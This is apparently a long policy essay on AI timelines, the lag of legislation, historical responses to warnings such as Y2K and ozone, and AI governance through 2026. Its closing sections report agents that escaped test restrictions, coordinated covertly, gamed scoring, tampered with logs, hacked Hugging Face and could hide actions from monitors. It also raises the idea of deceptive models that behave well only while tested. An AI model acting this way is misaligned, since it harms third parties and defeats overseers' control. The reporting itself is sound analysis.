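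In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

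The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking even if Anthropic's ratings are generous. But the AI Futures Project and its critics both expected AI to do a growing share of the work. They disagree about whether research will then accelerate sharply. A company could have AI lead a quarter of its projects without making discoveries much faster, because its progress might depend on the remaining projects or on how much computing power it has for experiments.

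### How far AI moves while a law passes

If a law takes two years to come into force and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, AI will be able to do tasks about eleven times as long by then. If the length doubles every four months, the tasks will be 64 times as long. The table gives the growth for other delays.

| Time to act | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
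|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 64 times |
| Five years and four months | 565 times | 65,536 times |

The last row shows how long the European Union needed for its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began only in August 2026. Actual growth over that period lies between the two columns because the doubling time shortened. From March 2023 to March 2026 alone, METR's figure rose from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours, a more than 270-fold increase.

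The delay may be less serious than it looks from these numbers, because AI that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. Some dangers may appear at a certain level of ability and then grow very little. Others depend on reliability, and in METR's main figure, a model counts as able to do a task even if it fails half the time. A hospital couldn't use such a model without close supervision, but it might be good enough for a criminal who can try again.

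A delay is harmful only if the danger arrives before the law does. Suppose that AI can now do 16-hour tasks and becomes dangerous when it can do 160-hour tasks, about a month's work. That takes 13 months if the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, and 23 months if it doubles every seven. If legislators begin today on a law that takes two years, it will come 11 months late in the first case and less than a month late in the second. If the danger begins only at 2,000 hours, about a year's work, the law will arrive in time at either growth rate. Had legislators started a year ago, it would arrive in time in all four cases, so when growth is this fast, starting early can matter more than knowing exactly when AI becomes dangerous.

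Legislators can also change a bill before passing it. The AI Act's first draft came 19 months before ChatGPT and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so the EU's legislators added them during the negotiations. A law can leave the details to a regulator, who can update the required tests without going back to parliament. Presidents and ministers can sometimes act within weeks, though Narayanan and Kapoor warn that emergency powers bypass the usual democratic checks.

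Companies can act even faster. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models in September 2026, within five days of an agent getting around its internet restrictions. Capabilities barely advance in five days, as the first row of the table shows. But a company has to notice the problem and be willing to stop, and if its rivals continue training, the pause gives legislators no extra time.

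### How much the forecasts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported that the median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

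Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. An expert who gave the median answer to both questions would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

*AI 2027* gives a much earlier date. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and his co-authors Lifland and Larsen both had medians of 2031. By November, according to the joint statement in Asterisk, the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time of METR's horizon at four to four and a half months, close to the faster column in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

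Governments could learn much more by trial and error by 2050 than by 2030. A legislature that needs two years for each law could pass twelve in succession by 2050 but only two by 2030, which would leave little time to find out what was wrong with the first.

However, AGI may be the wrong milestone for this purpose. Both definitions require AI to be good at almost everything, and a system could help someone make a weapon long before it could replace a good lawyer. Two forecasters can therefore disagree by decades about AGI and still agree about when AI will become dangerous. Easier definitions have the opposite problem, because AI could meet them before it becomes dangerous. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by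 exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Overconfidence about AI dates back to the start of the field. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. Recent forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

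The joint statement's expectation about benchmarks may come true early. One of the tests it named was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI.

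The same statement predicted that AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If the results are correct and the model did most of the work alone, the prediction was wrong, at least for mathematics, more than two years before its deadline.

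Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This casts doubt on the idea that people are already close to as persuasive as possible. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment.

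Forecasts about society have a worse record than forecasts about the technology. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, but Narayanan and Kapoor said in September 2025 that this had not happened. Few foresaw how attached some users would become to chatbots. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say he was mostly wrong even about the direction of its social effects. Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them.

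One essay is weak evidence, and Kokotajlo may be unusually good at predicting technology. But his record is a reason to put wide error margins on any estimate that depends on how people respond.

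## How societies have responded to earlier warnings

If forecasts of how people will respond to AI are so unreliable, it makes sense to check how people responded to earlier threats. Schubert based sleepwalk bias on such cases, and his readers answered with cases of their own. He then added to *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* five conditions that make a society more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster:

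- the disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- it is unclear whether the disaster will happen, or the people who could act can't easily see it coming;
- people can see it, but it doesn't feel pressing enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns;
- the parties are in conflict, or each leaves the work to the others, which economists call free-riding;
- the problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

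Speed, visibility and salience affect whether people notice a danger in time. Conflict and technical difficulty affect whether they can do anything about it.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, which meant many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew how much damage this would do if it wasn't fixed. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that it might be "a bump in the road" or might set off a worldwide recession. By early 1999 his committee expected no major breakdown of essential services in the United States and thought the worst effects would be abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

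Most of the response to the Year 2000 computer problem came late. Britain set up a task force in 1996, and President Clinton created a council in February 1998. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first meeting on the problem, in December 1998. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, thought half of the delegates weren't sure why they had come. Six months later, more than 170 countries sent delegates, and nearly all had begun serious national programmes, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

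Koskinen estimated that Y2K fixes cost $100 billion in the United States and another $100 billion elsewhere, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). Other estimates of the world total go up to $500 billion.

On the day, very little went wrong. A New Yorker got a $91,250 bill for renting a film for a hundred years. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched repair. One fault did serious harm when a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

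### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on preventing Y2K faults was wasted. He thought that organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, except in a few critical systems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet Italy had no more trouble than Australia. Many small businesses and schools did little to prepare and were fine too. More than 70% of American companies surveyed before 2000 said they had already had date-related faults, but the public had noticed hardly any of them.

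*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) defended the repairs. Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he knew the work well but also had an interest in its reputation. He listed faults that engineers found in time. A Swedish nuclear plant moved its computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler did the same at a car factory in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out.

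The uneventful New Year in 2000 can't settle whether unrepaired computers would have caused a disaster, because people who thought the problem was minor and people who thought the repairs would work would both have expected it. Suppose someone thought in 1999 that there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and a 90% chance that the repairs would prevent it. After nothing happened, they should have lowered the 50% only to 47%.

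Countries that made few repairs are more informative. If such a country had only a 20% chance of escaping a real danger, its quiet New Year should lower the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 17%. But other countries' work may have protected it. Thomas says suppliers had corrected their products by then, and automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. The Senate Special Committee adds that multinational companies had fixed their foreign offices and many organisations had simply turned their clocks back. If all this raised the country's chance of escaping to 70%, the probability that the danger was real falls only to 41%.

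Italy also did more than Quiggin's account suggests. Thomas cites figures from the market research company IDC that put Italian spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Because Italy still spent about half as much as the United States, the comparison is better evidence that the United States overspent than that nobody needed to spend anything. IDC itself took a middle position. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that it blamed hype for $70 billion of the cost, which is a little over a fifth of its worldwide estimate.

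Tests like those at the Swedish plant are the best evidence left after a successful repair, because they show what an unrepaired machine would have done. Not all of them support Thomas. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three. In early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail, but by the end of that year tests suggested that only 0.001% would. The tests also can't show how quickly staff would have got a failed machine working again, or whether many failures at once would have overwhelmed them.

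Thomas concedes that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat, and Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair, but much between these two points remains in dispute. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin thought the issue would never be resolved. Neither Australia nor the United States had seriously studied the costs and benefits.

The Y2K case is good evidence that governments and companies can act on a warning before any disaster, but weak evidence about how much risk they removed by acting. It is also a fairly clean test of sleepwalk bias, which Schubert describes as the mistake of underestimating how much people will do to avert a danger. The Senate committee had expected trouble abroad, and it later admitted that it had underestimated how much repair work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. If the danger was also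 smaller than expected, that mistake explains only part of why there was so little trouble.

The Y2K threat was unusually easy to act on. Everyone knew its date and cause, and a company that repaired its own computers got most of the benefit. Managers also had personal reasons to act. Quiggin points out that someone who argued for waiting would get little credit if all went well and much of the blame if it didn't, while someone who spent too much could always say the spending had worked. Phillimore and Davison note in *A precautionary tale* that the corporations and governments that championed Y2K precautions routinely oppose precautions against environmental dangers such as global warming.

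### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Later forecasts, which assumed that factories would keep making CFCs at about the current rate, changed considerably. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual loss of about 7% of the ozone. Its forecast rose to more than twice that in 1979, then fell to 2–4% in 1984.

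The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but world production later rose again. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were the cause of the hole. The treaty at first only halved production of the main CFCs, but later amendments ended their production.

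The US Environmental Protection Agency expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country about $21 billion by 2075 and to bring benefits more than a hundred times as large, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066.

Free-riding could have ruined the Montreal Protocol, since a country that kept making CFCs would have shared in the ozone layer's recovery without paying for it. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes.

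The danger here is harder to doubt than with the computers, because scientists had measured the damage and could work out the chemistry. But the response took 13 years from the first warning and became much stronger only after the damage was visible.

### Climate change and the financial crisis

In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions followed business as usual. Governments adopted a framework treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Warming since 1990 has been slower than projected, at a little over 0.2°C per decade, partly because the Montreal Protocol cut ozone-depleting CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases.

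The International Energy Agency estimated investment in clean energy at about $2 trillion in 2024, though people would have spent much of that on energy anyway. Projections of warming by 2100 under current policies have fallen from roughly 3.5°C at the time of the Paris Agreement to just under 3°C. Whether this counts as sleepwalking depends on the standard, since countries have done far more than nothing but far less than they promised.

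Schubert attributes the slow response to low salience and free-riding. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes a related problem, which is that for many hazards the costs of prevention are tangible and come soon, while the costs of failing to act are diffuse and come later. By contrast, a manager who ignored the year 2000 problem could expect to be blamed on a known date.

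The financial crisis of 2008 also followed an early warning. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told central bankers that financial firms had incentives to take hidden risks, and that banks might stop lending to one another after heavy losses. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called his premise misguided. American regulators issued guidance on risky mortgages in 2006, when banks had already made many of the worst loans. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress authorised a $700 billion rescue in less than three weeks, but the United States still lost nearly nine million jobs.

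Prices and profits were rising until shortly before the crash, and regulators couldn't see which banks would bear the losses. The response was fast once the danger was obvious, but by then it could only limit the damage.

| Condition | Year 2000 problem | Ozone layer | Climate change | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | No, the date was known | No | No | Slow build-up, sudden collapse |
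| Hard to see | Partly, but engineers could test for it | Yes, until 1985 | Less and less since the 1980s | Yes |
| Not salient | No, by 1998 | Briefly | Yes | Yes, while prices rose |
| Conflict or free-riding | Little | Some, which the treaty reduced | Severe | Some, as banks competed |
| Harder than expected | No, repairs got cheaper | No, substitutes worked | Partly | Hard to judge |

The pattern is what Schubert would expect, but four cases can't confirm it. He named two of them when he drew up the list, and it is easy to find a condition that explains an outcome once the outcome is known.

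### Why counting cases proves little

Someone arguing that societies usually act on warnings can cite the ozone layer, the year 2000 problem and predicted famines that never came, while someone arguing the opposite can cite asbestos, the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. The same case can also support either view. Most people remember the response to CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, as a success, but the European Environment Agency includes CFCs among hazards where earlier warnings might have led to earlier action.

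Collections of cases usually reflect what their compilers were looking for. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner point out that most of the agency's cases are hazards that people were warned about but did nothing to prevent. Those cases are useful for studying how warnings fail, but not for estimating how often they do.

People also remember disasters more often than successful prevention. Suppose societies face 100 real dangers and prevent 80 of them. If historians remember 18 of the 20 disasters but only 8 of the 80 successes, disasters make up 69% of the remembered cases, though the true failure rate was 20%. But false alarms can make societies look better at preventing disasters than they are, because taking precautions against a danger that never existed looks the same as a success.

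Allan Mazur of Syracuse University has come closest to using a fair sample, because he didn't choose the cases himself. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he took 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified. With a generation's hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from government officials or campaigners. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be true as others.

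That puts the share of valid warnings at 58%, but with only 31 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Lawless also selected controversies, so he would have missed any warning that everyone quietly heeded or ignored. Mazur assessed whether the warnings were true, but testing for sleepwalk bias requires a record of what forecasters expected others to do.

To build a better sample, researchers would collect every warning of a certain kind from a fixed source, such as all the hazards raised in a parliament's hearings over ten years, before looking at what happened next. For each warning, they would record whether it assumed that nobody would act and what response the speaker expected. They would then record what people did and when, what it cost, and how much harm followed. People who didn't know the outcome would have to estimate what would have happened without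 a response, using tests and measurements like those for computers and ozone. Even this sample would probably contain few threats that resemble AI.

### What survivors can't see

Extinction threats pose a further problem that no sampling method can fix, because only survivors can look back at the record. Suppose 1,000 worlds each face five threats, and each threat has a 50% chance of wiping out everyone. About 31 worlds survive all five. If the chance is only 1%, about 951 survive. Historians in every surviving world, reckless or careful, will find that their ancestors survived every time. A perfect record is therefore weaker evidence of competence than it seems. Some philosophers think it is still evidence, because careful worlds survive more often, while others think it is no evidence at all.

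Near misses can help people judge a risk because people survive to record them. *People will try to make ASI* describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when sunlight on clouds triggered a satellite warning that the United States had launched five missiles. He had minutes to decide and, partly on instinct, told his commanders that it was a false alarm. The dialogue cites about twenty other near misses. They suggest that the world has avoided nuclear war partly through luck, although each account depends on a judgement about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

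The problem applies only to disasters that leave nobody to study them. Financial crises, pandemics and wars leave survivors who can study them. If societies handle those badly, that is some reason to expect them to handle worse disasters badly too, though people may try harder when everything is at stake.

### AI on the five conditions

AI development has no fixed deadline, as the Y2K problem did at midnight on 31 December 1999. In the hopeful view, small disasters will come before large ones, and governments can move as fast as those that went from puzzlement to national programmes in six months. In the pessimistic view, governments will take as long as the 13 years they took to respond to ozone depletion. At that pace, a response would have had to begin in 2017 to be ready by 2030, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI as of November 2025.

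AI differs most from the threats that people handled well in how hard its dangers are to see. The Ethics Centre contrasts it with climate change, which scientists can track with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, whereas nobody can reliably verify that a highly capable system is aligned with people's intentions. Developers can test models in advance, which is a reason for hope, but these tests may be less reliable than the ones engineers ran for the Y2K bug. Those engineers turned computers' clocks forward, and a computer with a false date behaves just as it would on the real one. A deceptive model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

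A dramatic event can draw attention to a danger even when the facts were already public. According to *Warning shots*, the US National Science Foundation's budget in 1959 was three times what it had been before Sputnik. Optimists might hope that an AI incident could do the same for safety. Alice, the pessimist in *People will try to make ASI*, doubts it because people understand that bombs are bad, but are used to machines as tools and have no experience of intelligent adversaries. The response to the ozone hole suggests she may be too pessimistic, since voters understood the risk of skin cancer even though few understood the chemistry.

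CFCs are again the hopeful comparison for conflict and free-riding. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so governments have few parties to bring into an agreement, and the Montreal Protocol shows that trade restrictions and payments can keep countries in one. But CFC makers could earn money from substitutes, and no country feared that a rival would use CFCs to dominate it. If AI brings the military and economic advantage assumed in Tan's model, countries will give up far more by holding back than they did by switching refrigerants.

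It is unclear whether making AI safe will be harder than people expect. Repairing computers and replacing CFCs both turned out easier than expected, because people developed better tools and materials once they had reason to. Shah similarly hopes that AI will speed up safety research. But in both earlier cases, engineers knew from the start what a solution would look like and could check whether they had one. For AI systems more capable than people, researchers don't yet agree on what a solution would look like or how to check for one. Someone who expects them to agree soon can reasonably treat the ozone treaty as a precedent. Someone at MIRI would say the treaty worked only because chemists already knew what to ban.

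## How governments, companies and the public have responded to AI since 2023

Governments, companies and the public have had more than three years to respond to AI since language models startled them in 2023. That is long enough to compare their response with what each view would lead us to expect, and with earlier responses to ozone depletion and the year 2000 problem.

The comparison goes wrong if every reaction counts the same, so it helps to sort responses into four grades:

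- attention, when people hold hearings and summits or sign statements about a danger;
- voluntary commitment, when a company or government promises something and can drop the promise without penalty;
- binding rule, when the law requires something;
- enforcement, when an authority checks whether people comply and punishes those who don't.

The rival views disagree about how many responses will reach the last two grades, and how soon, but they expect similar levels of attention to AI risk. Many people in Hobbhahn's pessimistic story are alarmed, so hearings and statements are not evidence against it.

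The grades measure how hard a response is to abandon, not how much risk it removes. A company's voluntary decision to stop training a dangerous model may reduce risk more than a law that requires the company to file a report.

### What became of the promises of 2023

Much of Barnett's optimism rested on what happened in 2023, including the statement on extinction. In July, seven leading companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. At the British summit in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

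President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the only binding item on Barnett's list. It required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A forecaster who had lowered their risk estimate in 2023 because they expected the order to last would have had to raise it again.

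The British government set up an institute to test advanced AI models. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still tests them. The international AI summits also continued, although the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025.

The voluntary promises became more specific, then weaker. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Anthropic, which had made a similar promise in 2023, dropped it in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

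Tan's model predicts this almost exactly. The promise lapsed in the case where it mattered most, since a company without a significant lead is in a close race.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which had 100 expert contributors in 2026. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026) that companies had made more safety commitments over the past year, but that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. His example was hacking, where models had become useful to attackers faster than companies had learned to detect and block attacks. He also expected that growing evidence of danger would make countries more willing to cooperate, as they had on nuclear weapons. In effect, he agreed with Anna about the record so far but leaned towards Ben's view of the future.

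### Rules with the force of law

The European Union has the strictest binding rules. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that make the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will use them.

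In the same summer, the EU relaxed another part of the law. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to meet new requirements in August 2026. They now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay fits the view that industry can wear legislators down. But the delayed requirements mostly address unfair or faulty decisions about individuals, and the EU did not delay the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk.

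American states have gone further than Congress. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and let the state sue them. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of that size.

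New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Both states' laws mainly require openness, which makes it harder for a company to hide a danger but leaves it a lot of freedom in how to respond.

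Congress has passed no comparable law. The Senate did protect state AI laws in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on them from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, but none of these aims is about losing control of an AI system.

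After Anthropic's Mythos model was shown in the spring to be capable of carrying out cyberattacks, Trump issued an executive order in June intended to give the government more visibility into models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* (2026). A later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

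### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest warning shot so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several of its models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards but were supposed to have no internet access. They got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

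Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents used an unauthorised message board for several days to coordinate an attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

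The agents seem to have wanted a high score. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that they found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. The investigators thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents harmed the company while pursuing a goal that nobody had meant to give them, and nothing suggests that they wanted to harm it.

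The behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and had failed to act on others. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

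The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, but they couldn't say much about those earlier months. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, the company they were investigating, had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

Shah predicted that people would catch AI systems misbehaving before any could cause extinction, and that developers would then fix the cause. He was right about the first part. The second is less clear, because OpenAI investigated thoroughly only after its agents had broken into another company. His critic, who expected developers to tolerate a flaw until it caused an accident, could cite the weeks between May and July as evidence.

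OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, the safeguards existed, but nobody had switched them on where the most dangerous models were running. That was a failure to act, which is easier to correct than a failure of the technology.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". That fear is reasonable if more capable agents get better at hiding their cooperation, but less so if companies' monitoring improves faster than agents' ability to evade it. Some evidence on this emerged over the next few months.

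### Pauses and repairs

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI held back some of its training in August and moved resources to safety. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic did this even though it had withdrawn its promise to pause six months earlier.

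On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company suspended all training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. Some of these agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI's repairs after July had evidently not been enough.

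OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said they had found several further weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

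The two pauses at OpenAI lasted about 25 days in total, about a fifth of the four months it has recently taken for the length of tasks AI can do to double. The August pause also covered only part of the company's training, so the pauses gave legislators almost no extra time. They were more useful for repairs, since the engineers found and fixed flaws they would otherwise have left in place.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best single piece of evidence for Shah's view of developers, because no law required the company to withhold the model and the problem had shown up in testing rather than in an accident.

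Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further in September with an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first measure, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Only the other two measures would slow development, but they require rivals to agree, and neither company committed to starting alone.

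### The response in Washington

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. It provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and three days earlier he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

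Barnett inferred from the reaction in 2023 that more powerful systems would provoke a stronger one. The federal government did not follow that pattern. It issued a binding order in 2023, partly in response to systems that had done little harm, but in 2026, after AI agents had attacked a real company, the president and the industry agreed on a voluntary accord.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has more power than the accord gives anyone. Reuters reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it. An investigation is a step towards enforcement but may end without a penalty.

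In November, a global outage hit hundreds of millions of Microsoft users, and a nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that security experts thought the likely cause was companies rushing to patch weaknesses that AI tools had uncovered, while the government's top intelligence official described separate faults linked to maintenance and technical changes. If the experts are right, companies caused the damage while trying to protect themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy of resilience depends on defenders fixing flaws quickly, but quick repairs carry risks too.

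Trump responded to a visible failure by replacing his cyber director within days, but that does little about the models that find the flaws. Legislators who disagree about the cause of an outage are also unlikely to agree on a law that would prevent the next one.

Congress may yet act. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the main proposals:

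- federal safety standards for AI systems;
- continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models;
- compulsory reporting of incidents;
- transparency rules for high-risk models;
- a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems after a breach.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. As of early December, legislators hadn't agreed on which AI proposals to pass or whether federal rules should override state ones. Trump could also veto a bill, and the two-thirds majorities needed to overturn his veto would require many Republican votes.

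Some Republicans do want rules for AI. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick said AI companies were asking Congress to regulate them because none wanted to restrain itself while a competitor carried on (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place" without international AI guardrails*, 2026). Regulation could free a country's own companies from Tan's race, but Fitzpatrick also said American rules would fail if China had none.

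### Talks between the United States and China

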